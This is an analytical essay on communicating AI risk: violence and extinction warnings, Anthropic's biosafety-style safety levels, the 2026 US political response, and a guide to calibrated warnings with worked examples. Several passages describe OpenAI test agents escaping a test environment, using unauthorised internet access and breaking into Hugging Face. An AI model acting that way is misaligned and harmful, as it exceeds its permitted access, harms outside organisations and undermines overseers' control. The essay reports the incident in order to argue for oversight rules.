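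There is little evidence about the attackers. In the San Francisco case, authorities found a manifesto, which they attributed to the suspect, warning that AI would cause human extinction and threatening murder. The manifesto shares a subject with the warnings, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, the suspect had read or whether they led him to violence. Nor does it show that he threw the bomb, which was still an allegation when Angelo wrote. In the Indiana case, the only clue to a motive was the sign. People oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise, so the shooting is not evidence about extinction warnings. Both attacks also happened about five months before Coxon's thread, so the thread can't have contributed to them.

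There is still a serious argument that extinction warnings are more likely than other warnings about AI to provoke violence. Most people accept that violence can be justified to stop a murderer, and someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone could apply the same reasoning to them. Warnings about job losses or biased software are unlikely to encourage this. Only a tiny number of people need to think this way for an executive to be in danger. If 100 million people heard a warning and it led one of them to kill someone, no poll or experiment could detect the effect.

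But people could use the same reasoning to silence almost any grave accusation. Violent people have also taken up causes such as animal welfare and opposition to abortion, and few would conclude that nobody may argue for those causes in public. How someone reacts to a warning that AI could kill everyone doesn't affect whether the warning is true. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than an attack would.

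A speaker's responsibility therefore depends largely on what the warning contains. A warning that presents an executive as a murderer, treats disaster as certain and leaves out every lawful response gives a violent person more encouragement than one that states the odds and names a bill to support. People who warn about AI can also point out that violence would be unlikely to stop the research, since rival companies could continue it.

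Some online commenters cheered the San Francisco attack, writing "He's not scared enough" or calling for the suspect to be freed. Angelo took these comments as a sign of widespread fear. People who comment on news stories are a small, self-selected group, and some write whatever will get a reaction, so the comments don't show how many Americans approved of the attack. A poll could have measured approval, and whether the attack lowered trust in people who warn about AI.

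## What warnings and comparisons have done to policy

People who warn about AI usually want companies or governments to behave differently, but their success is easy to overstate. Politicians can talk about a danger for years without making a binding rule, one that can be enforced against an unwilling company. The warnings of 2026 led to a great deal of talk in Washington but no federal law, while an earlier, much quieter comparison with biology had more effect.

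### From biosafety levels to AI safety levels

A laboratory that wants to study tuberculosis bacteria starts with what scientists already know about them, including how they spread, how ill they make people and whether a treatment exists. It then considers the planned work, since procedures that throw droplets into the air are riskier than looking at a killed sample. These answers determine the biosafety level, which sets the requirements for training, equipment and the building. Tuberculosis usually calls for level 3, with restricted access and a ventilation system that draws air into the laboratory. Ebola calls for level 4, where staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle samples inside sealed cabinets. Because the laboratory knows the organism, it can have the containment ready before the first sample arrives.

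Anthropic announced its AI safety levels in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules "modeled loosely" on the biosafety standards. The company names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon to someone with basic scientific training. It tests new models for that ability and applies stricter safeguards if a model has it, or if the company can't show that the model is well short of it. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model, and others protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from thieves. Under level 2, Anthropic trains models to refuse dangerous requests and defends the weights against opportunistic theft. Level 3 safeguards are meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

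The borrowing from biology fits AI poorly in three ways. The first is timing, because a new AI model's dangers can't be looked up in advance, as a known pathogen's can. Anthropic has to build a model before it can find out what the model can do, and users may discover abilities that the testers missed. A new model is more like an enhanced virus than a known one, since virologists who alter a flu strain also can't be sure beforehand how dangerous it will be. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to allow for this by requiring tests during training each time the effective computing power used had grown fourfold.

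Containment also means something different for AI. In a level 4 laboratory, an airtight room both keeps the virus in and keeps the public away from it. An AI company sells the public access to its model, so it has to filter the model's answers as well as guard the weights. If someone steals the weights, they can make any number of copies, which the company can't recall or switch off.

The other weakness is that Anthropic itself writes the levels, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can rewrite the policy. US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, by contrast, have to register with the federal government and accept inspections.

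### How the policy changed

The system's first hard case was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic said it was switching on level 3 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. It had already started preparing because it expected a model to reach the threshold soon, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Switching on the protections was a sensible response to an inconclusive test, because unnecessary filters do much less harm than missing ones. A careful virologist would also treat an unfamiliar strain as dangerous until there was good evidence that it wasn't.

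The same release prompted a forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which criticised the company for dropping an earlier promise. The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to define level 4 before it trained any model that reached level 3, and a later version removed this commitment. One commenter wondered whether the company had technically kept its word, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached level 3. When a company can edit its promise and also decide whether a model triggers it, outsiders can do little except argue about technicalities.

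A larger revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 and wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings". It loosened its original commitment to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards weren't ready, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular public reports on risk. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped to develop the policy, the original idea was to force companies to develop protections quickly. A company that has declared it can't safely train a certain model without certain protections has a strong reason to finish them. But that only works if the company would really stop, and stopping while rivals carry on hurts the company and may not make anyone safer.

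GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concluded that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep, though GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This conclusion is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also shows how far the policy had moved from the biosafety levels it was modelled on, which would reassure nobody if a laboratory could lower its level because another laboratory had.

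The levels have become less prominent. In 2023 Anthropic called them "central to our plan". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, puts its notes on AI safety levels in an appendix, while its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. It also has a section on external review, which partly addresses the complaint about self-grading. GovAI had found that the February version still relied largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

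Even so, part of the idea became law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies that tied safeguards to measured abilities, and in September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it. The law has no levels and doesn't specify which abilities call for which safeguards, so companies still assess themselves, but the state can now fine a company that breaks its own published rules. The biosafety comparison wasn't the only influence on legislators, who had also been hearing warnings of catastrophe for more than two years. But it made the law much easier to write by giving them a practice that companies already followed.

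### From the July statement to the November remarks

The warnings of 2026 came faster and reached far more people. To judge what caused each response, it helps to check what the person responding had said before, what reasons they gave and what had just happened.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Likeliest explanation | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees ask for tools to control the pace of AI | Fear of automated AI research; the breach brought attention | No |
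| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Automated AI research and the breach | No, but Anthropic makes a promise of its own |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger a hoax | Existing politics, provoked by the warnings | No |
| Late September | Senate talks on AI safety stall | Existing politics | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | The breach and later incidents, with politics keeping it voluntary | No |
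| 4 October | Trump announces a task force | The same, and probably the coming elections | No |
| November | Trump accepts "guardrails" but opposes robust regulation | Existing politics | No |

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

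The employees asked for a way to slow AI down but didn't ask for a slowdown. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, nevertheless reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down, and a caption linked the appeal to OpenAI's security incident. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach about a week earlier, so the breach probably helped the statement get noticed. But the employees didn't mention the breach in the statement, and their argument didn't depend on it. They also didn't compare AI to a pathogen or a weapon.

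The breach did change Dario Amodei's argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei warned that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most such warnings, this forecast has a deadline, though it concerns what a swarm could do rather than what one will do. Testers could check it on an isolated network.

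The essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may explain the timing, but Amodei's stated reasons were older. He had also changed his mind. He wrote that the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argued that today's models misbehave in informative ways, so researchers could use the extra time.

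Under the plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would finally try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei modeled the first step on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Banking is a better model than a biosafety laboratory for preventing companies from grading themselves, because the supervisor doesn't work for the bank. Anthropic promised to take the first step whether or not anyone else did, and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

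Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026) was more critical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. This objection is weaker against Amodei's plan than against the old safety levels, because Amodei wanted governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. But the government didn't require them, so the objection fully applies to what happened next.

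### Trump's change of tone

Trump replied to the company heads on 14 September. Besides calling the danger a hoax, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News. The warnings prompted the reply, but he had taken a similar position before. He revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own. Basu reported that Trump put fears about AI in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation, and saw the AI boom as part of his legacy.

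Fifteen days later he met the companies he had been criticising. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, agreeing to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as more or less finished.

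The accord probably came about because of the breach and the incidents that followed, since warnings alone had drawn only abuse two weeks earlier. Its emphasis on outside evaluators resembles Amodei's plan, so the September warnings may have influenced the wording. Nobody can enforce the accord because of existing politics. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that does bind government staff, requiring them to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

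On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Its members were to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A task force can lead to rules or delay them. Congressional elections were a month away, and ABC News had noted in September that AI was becoming a political liability, so Trump had a reason to appear to be acting whatever he thought of the danger.

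Reuters reported in early November that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In ten weeks his statements had gone from denying the danger to admitting some of it, but his position on regulation had hardly changed. His main reason was competition with China, as it had been in September.

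### Congress

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might fail even to introduce a joint bill before the election.

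Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders had opposing positions on AI long before the breach. In 2025 Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. He then proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. In December 2025 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called for a moratorium on new data centres, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with the technology. Any claim that the warnings of 2026 influenced either senator needs evidence that his position changed. If Cruz warns against heavy regulation or Sanders demands a halt, they are using the news to support what they already believed.

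Amodei gives another explanation for the inaction in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Congress is slow, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the companies were asking for rules that the president did not want. A faster Congress would still have needed his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

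### Wrong remedies or no remedies

Kate Klonick argued after the breach that dramatic stories lead lawmakers to the wrong remedies, such as a kill switch for an all-powerful machine when the company needed audits and liability. Trump's remarks give this some support. He assured a conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over", which is easier to say to an audience of investors, and more popular with them, than that nobody should inspect the security of an AI company's test environment. Because people warning about AI had talked about the end of the world, he could dismiss them without discussing inspections.

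But the remedies Washington wrote down in September were ordinary. Audits, outside evaluators and board oversight are close to what Klonick wanted. The accord's main fault is that a company can ignore it, and a less frightening description of the breach would not obviously have fixed that.

Defenders of dramatic warnings reply that nothing milder had worked. The employees' very sober statement in July led to no federal rule. Within a month of Coxon's thread in September, the companies had an accord and the government had a task force. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dramatic warnings didn't produce a federal rule either. The public was also learning more about the breach over the same weeks, after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed accounts in late August.

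News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in late September that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on the cost to consumers of AI's electricity use. Voters see their electricity bills every month, and both parties can complain about them without taking a position on superintelligence. Concerns other than extinction can therefore get lawmakers' attention, though lowering electricity bills would do nothing to stop the next breach.

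Amodei (2026) has also blamed dramatic language for the resistance. He wrote in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. He may be partly right, but his own experience counts against this explanation. His September essay was fairly measured, praised AI's benefits at length and rejected a halt, yet Trump called the danger a hoax two days later. A careful tone is worth having for other reasons, but it doesn't protect a speaker from opponents who object to the policy.

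### The gain-of-function ban as a model

In July 2026 the US government stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research. A virologist who loses federal funding may have to close the laboratory. The same measure would do little to restrain AI companies, which some people compare to virus laboratories, because they don't need the government's money. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In 2025 the Pentagon gave several AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is less than 1 percent of that sum.

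The government has other powers over private AI companies. According to ABC News, it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But a standing rule for every developer would need a law from Congress, just as a ban on privately funded virus research would.

Legislators would also find it hard to define what such a law prohibits. The virus policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and most biologists never do anything that could produce them. A frontier AI company tries to make its models better at almost everything, and the training that helps a model find faults in its owner's software also helps it find faults in other people's. A ban on dangerous new abilities would therefore cover much of the company's ordinary work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a narrower law, which would include risk assessments, testing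 and audits, embedded evaluators, a controlled pace, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. Legislators would still have to decide how much AI help is too much at companies where AI already writes most of the code.

The virus policy's procedures would transfer to AI better than its prohibition would. Independent review, audits of what scientists declare and a 24-hour deadline for reporting accidents could work whether or not AI resembles a virus, and Congress could enforce them with fines instead of the loss of grants. If a 24-hour rule had covered the unauthorised messages and internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026, a regulator could have known about them more than a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

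## Writing a warning that fits the evidence

Anyone drafting a warning about AI can ask what a careful listener would ask, which is whether the claim fits the evidence and whether the audience can judge it. These questions catch most faults in a finished draft. Six steps help with writing the draft itself.

1. Name the event, and the date by which it will or won't have happened.
2. Describe the evidence and how good it is.
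3. Give a probability or a range, and explain where it came from.
4. State what would raise or lower the estimate.
5. Disclose what the speaker stands to gain.
6. Propose something the audience or the government can do, and admit what it would cost.

Much of this follows five rules that Blastland and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) summarises them as informing rather than persuading, offering balance but not false balance, disclosing uncertainties, stating the quality of the evidence, and correcting likely misunderstandings in advance. The rules leave out the speaker's interests, but a warning about AI should include them because so many of the people giving such warnings work for AI companies.

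### The event, the date and the evidence

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write guides for patients, advises against the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify which people it means. It recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which gives the group and the period. "There is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe" is worse than the first diabetes sentence because "AI catastrophe" has no agreed meaning, as diabetes does among doctors. A good test of a warning is whether two people who disagree about AI would agree, on the date it gives, about whether the event had happened.

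A warning should make clear whether somebody measured something, saw it once or inferred it. Speakers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit their evidence is weak. Kerr and colleagues review earlier studies in which people did trust claims less when these were labelled as low-quality research, but that is the right response to such research. In other studies, scientists who disclosed the limits of their evidence lost no credibility, and sometimes gained some.

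Comparisons of risk also need a starting figure. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed more than 100 studies and found that relative differences, such as "cuts the risk in half", influence people more than absolute differences do. If a chatbot raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to two in a million, "AI doubles the risk" is true and frightening, but nearly useless without the starting figure.

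### Choosing the number

Many speakers prefer words such as "unlikely" because a number seems too precise, but people interpret these words very differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, in which the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21 percent. European drug labels use "rare" for risks between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. In one experiment described in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, 120 patients taking statins estimated the risk of a "rare" side effect at 18 percent on average when they saw only the word, and at 2.1 percent when they saw the equivalent number. Someone who calls extinction "a rare outcome" may therefore frighten people far more than intended.

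Experts don't agree on these words either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less. NATO's official scale starts "likely" at 60 percent, and the UN climate panel's starts it at 66 percent, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

The remedy is to put the number next to the probability word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 percent on average. With the official range in brackets after the word, the overlap was 66 percent. With a link to a table of definitions, the overlap was only 39 percent, because fewer than half the people clicked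 the link. A definition in a footnote or appendix will probably do little good.

The same number can also feel larger or smaller depending on its format. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people rated a risk written as "1 in x" about 30 points higher than the same risk written as a percentage. Since "1 in 10" is likely to alarm people more than "10 percent", giving both is fairer than choosing the one that produces the reaction the writer wants.

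Giving a range is usually more honest than giving a single figure, and it lowers trust very little. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four experiments in which 4,249 people were shown figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Adding a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Stating only that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. In a similar test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article, a range made no detectable difference to trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

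Those figures described the present, but warnings about AI are mostly forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern for projected Covid deaths in a study of 2,309 people in Britain. So "5 to 30 percent" is probably safer for a speaker's reputation than "nobody really knows". However, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which 8 to 20 percent of people took a range as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, although 25 to 49 percent took it as a sign of the opposite.

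Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. So a speaker with a very wide range has to say that it is wide, and why. This matters especially for AI, because the ranges in these experiments came from surveys and statistical models, whereas a probability of extinction is mostly somebody's judgement. Calling it "my own judgement" and giving the main reason for it prevents people from mistaking it for a measurement.

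### Revisions, interests and remedies

A speaker should name at least one finding that would lower the estimate and one that would raise it, preferably findings that could come within a year or two. If nothing could lower it, the estimate probably doesn't depend on evidence.

People who disclose an interest should say which outcome would benefit them. "I work in the industry" is too vague, because a new law might benefit some people in the industry and hurt others. If a speaker says "My company would sell more software if this bill passed," listeners know which bias to watch for.

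Fear appeals work better when they tell people what they can do. A fair warning also has to explain how the proposed measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost, because people need both to apply the cost-loss rule.

### Whether to inform or persuade

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* advises communicators to decide first whether to inform people or persuade them. Experts disagree about which to do when the danger is urgent.

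The case for persuasion starts with how policy is made. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When the public isn't paying attention to an issue, they argue, officials and organised interests decide it, and the technology industry has plenty of money for lobbying. An expert who only sets out the evidence evenly may be leaving the decision to lobbyists. Campaigns can also change policy. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. Detachment also looks absurd in a real emergency. Someone who smells smoke in a theatre should tell people to get out instead of assessing the evidence for a fire.

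The case for informing rather than persuading is that experts depend on a reputation they can lose. Writing as president of Switzerland's National Research Council, Egger argues in *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information* that researchers lose trust when they seem to be pursuing a mission of their own. This is a serious problem for AI researchers, because outsiders often can't check what they say about an unreleased model. If people come to think that researchers select facts to suit a policy, they have good reason to discount the next warning, even when it comes from someone more careful. Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy*, which draws on the statistician David Spiegelhalter's work, argues that communicators can't expect trust and can only try to deserve it.

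Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested the two approaches in two British experiments. In the first, 1,959 people read either a persuasive text about Covid vaccines, adapted from the National Health Service website, or a balanced version rewritten to follow the five rules. They trusted the two texts about equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. In the second, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power plant. They rated the balanced text more trustworthy than the persuasive one, 4.92 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale, but those who read the persuasive text were more supportive of the plant. In both experiments, the balanced text did best among people who started out neutral or sceptical.

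The gain in trust from balance was under 4 percent of the scale, and an advocate might happily give that up to get a law passed. But sceptics preferred balance, which matters to a speaker who wants to reach people who think AI danger is nonsense. Nobody recorded people's support for the plant beforehand, so the experiments can't show whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced text lowered it. People read one text once, so the results also don't show what years of one-sided messages would do. And both persuasive texts promoted something, whereas a warning tries to put people off.

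Presenting numbers persuasively may also achieve less than advocates hope. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues found much stronger evidence that such presentation changes how people perceive a health risk than that it changes their behaviour.

The best argument for informing an audience, which doesn't depend on trust, is that experts who are sure of an emergency are sometimes wrong, and people who have heard only one side can't notice the mistake. The theatre example has the same weakness as Hinton's car example, because the precaution in both requires almost no sacrifice. It also soon becomes clear whether there was a fire, but people might never learn whether halting AI development had been necessary.

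Urgency justifies speaking early. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the UN's climate panel should routinely report conclusions that are only "more likely than not", the phrase courts use, because that is relevant to law and policy. Urgency also justifies recommending a policy. A speaker can set out the evidence first and then say openly, "This is what I want you to do." Kerr and colleagues note that such a message is possible in theory and that somebody should test it. Urgency doesn't justify leaving out the range or the other side's best evidence to make the recommendation look stronger.

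### "AI labs are doing gain-of-function research on minds"

Suppose a security researcher whose employer sells software for monitoring AI agents wrote this sentence in December 2026. It is memorable, but nobody could check it. The researcher accuses every company by writing "AI labs". "Minds" could mean that the companies are experimenting on people's brains or that AI models are conscious, and the researcher has evidence for neither. "Gain-of-function research" will make many listeners think of Wuhan, and it misdescribes companies that build models mainly to sell them.

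The researcher knows that AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. So the forecast is about whether, by the end of 2027, there will be another publicly reported case of an AI system breaking into an outside organisation's computers during a test.

If such attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r). One attack in 2026 suggests a rate of 1, which gives a chance of 63 percent. Spreading that attack over the past three years gives a rate of one third and a chance of 28 percent. If more capable agents double the rate to 2, the chance is 86 percent. The researcher can reasonably say about 60 percent, with a range of 30 to 85. A single case is very weak evidence about a rate, so the range reflects the researcher's assumptions, not a statistical margin of error.

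For a **news interview**, the researcher could say:

> In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards, and the damage was limited. I think there's about a 60 percent chance that we'll hear of another attack like that in 2027, but it could be anywhere from 30 to 85 percent because we have only one case to go on. I'd lower that estimate if outside experts attacked these test systems and couldn't get through, and raise it if they got through easily. Congress could make companies report break-ins within a day, though that would take up some of their engineers' time. My employer sells monitoring software, so we'd probably gain from such a rule.

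The researcher now names OpenAI instead of "AI labs" because the example concerns only that company. The comparison with virus research is gone because an interview leaves no time to explain its limits, and the word "minds" is gone because the argument doesn't need it. The researcher mentions the missing safeguards and the limited damage because a critic would certainly bring them up. The rest is new and covers the forecast, its basis, what would change it, a remedy and its drawbacks, and the researcher's own interest in the matter. The whole warning takes about a minute to say.

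For a **legislative hearing**, the researcher has more time and an audience that writes laws:

> I think there is about a 60 percent chance (range 30 to 85) that in 2027 we will learn of another AI system breaking into an outside organisation's computers during a test. I base this on one attack. The low figure assumes one such attack every three years, and the high figure assumes that better agents will double the rate. Outside investigators have studied the attack, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. California and New York require reports only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. I recommend requiring a report within 24 hours whenever an AI system gets out of a test environment. Federally funded scientists must already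 report within 24 hours if they unexpectedly create a banned pathogen. AI models and pathogens differ, but in both cases a regulator can't respond to an accident it hasn't heard about. The rule would take up companies' staff time and produce some trivial reports. I would lower my estimate if independent testers could not break out of these test environments, and raise it if they broke out easily. My employer sells monitoring software and would probably gain from this rule.

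Lawyers know the phrase "more likely than not", and the brackets prevent anyone from taking it to mean 95 percent. The sentence about the agents' motive corrects a misunderstanding in advance, as Blastland's fifth rule recommends. This version describes the evidence at greater length because legislators can ask OpenAI for what is missing. The virus comparison is back, but it now supports one specific rule, and the researcher states its main limit.

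A **headline** has room for very little:

> OpenAI's test agents hacked another company; researcher wants 24-hour reporting rule

This headline keeps the observation and the recommendation but leaves out the forecast, which belongs in the first paragraph of the article along with the researcher's interest. The shorter, more exciting "60% chance of new AI attack" would mislead anyone who read no further, because it gives no range and doesn't define "attack". "Hacked" is informal but accurate.

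All three versions are duller than the original. If the researcher wants a vivid line, they could use a factual one, such as "About 700 AI agents joined an attack that nobody had told them to make."

### "AI doom is science fiction"

Suppose an investor in AI companies says on television that AI "doom" is "science fiction". "Doom" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, and the investor gives no date. Calling something science fiction is not evidence about whether it will happen, since submarines and Moon landings were once science fiction too.

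Suppose the investor means human extinction caused by AI by 2100. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The investor might settle on a figure between the two, about 1 percent.

In an interview, the investor could say:

> I think there's about a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster said 0.4 percent and the typical AI expert said 3 percent. Nobody can measure this, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, so my estimate may be too low. I'd raise it if an AI system kept running after its developer tried to shut it down, and lower it if outside testers showed that shutdown works reliably. I invest in AI companies and would lose money if the government halted their work. I'd oppose a halt but support outside testing, which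 would cost far less.

The investor has replaced "doom" with an event and a date, and "science fiction" with a number and its basis. Giving the number both as a percentage and as "1 in 100" avoids using only the format that makes it feel smaller. The investor includes the admission about AI progress because it is the best evidence against their own view.

At a hearing, the investor should also explain why extinction is so unlikely, for instance by naming the step in the usual argument that would probably fail, because legislators can question a reason more easily than a number. A fair headline would be "Investor puts risk of AI extinction by 2100 between 0.4 and 3 percent". It gives the event, date and range accurately, and the word "investor" hints at a financial interest.

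The new version is much less reassuring than the slogan, and some listeners will find a 1 percent chance of extinction terrifying. They may be right, and they could not have judged that from the slogan.

### Common faults and repairs

| Fault | How it shows in a text | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No event or date | "AI could end very badly" | Name something that opponents could agree had happened, and a deadline |
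| Odds given only in words | "a real possibility" | Put a number beside the words |
| Uncertainty without a size | "Nobody knows" | Give a range, and explain why it is wide |
| No starting figure | "AI doubles the risk" | Give the risk before and after |
| An inference presented as an observation | "Scientists are plotting" | Report what somebody saw, then mark the conclusion as a judgement |
| Only the worst case | Extinction, with no milder outcome | Add the likelier outcomes and their odds |
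| A loaded comparison | "Another lab leak" | Name the shared feature and the main difference, or drop the comparison |
| A label instead of a reason | "Doomer", "science fiction" | Say which step in the argument fails, and why |
| A hidden interest | "As an expert in the field" | Say who would gain or lose, and how |
| A remedy without a price | "We must stop this now" | Explain how the measure would work and what it would cost |
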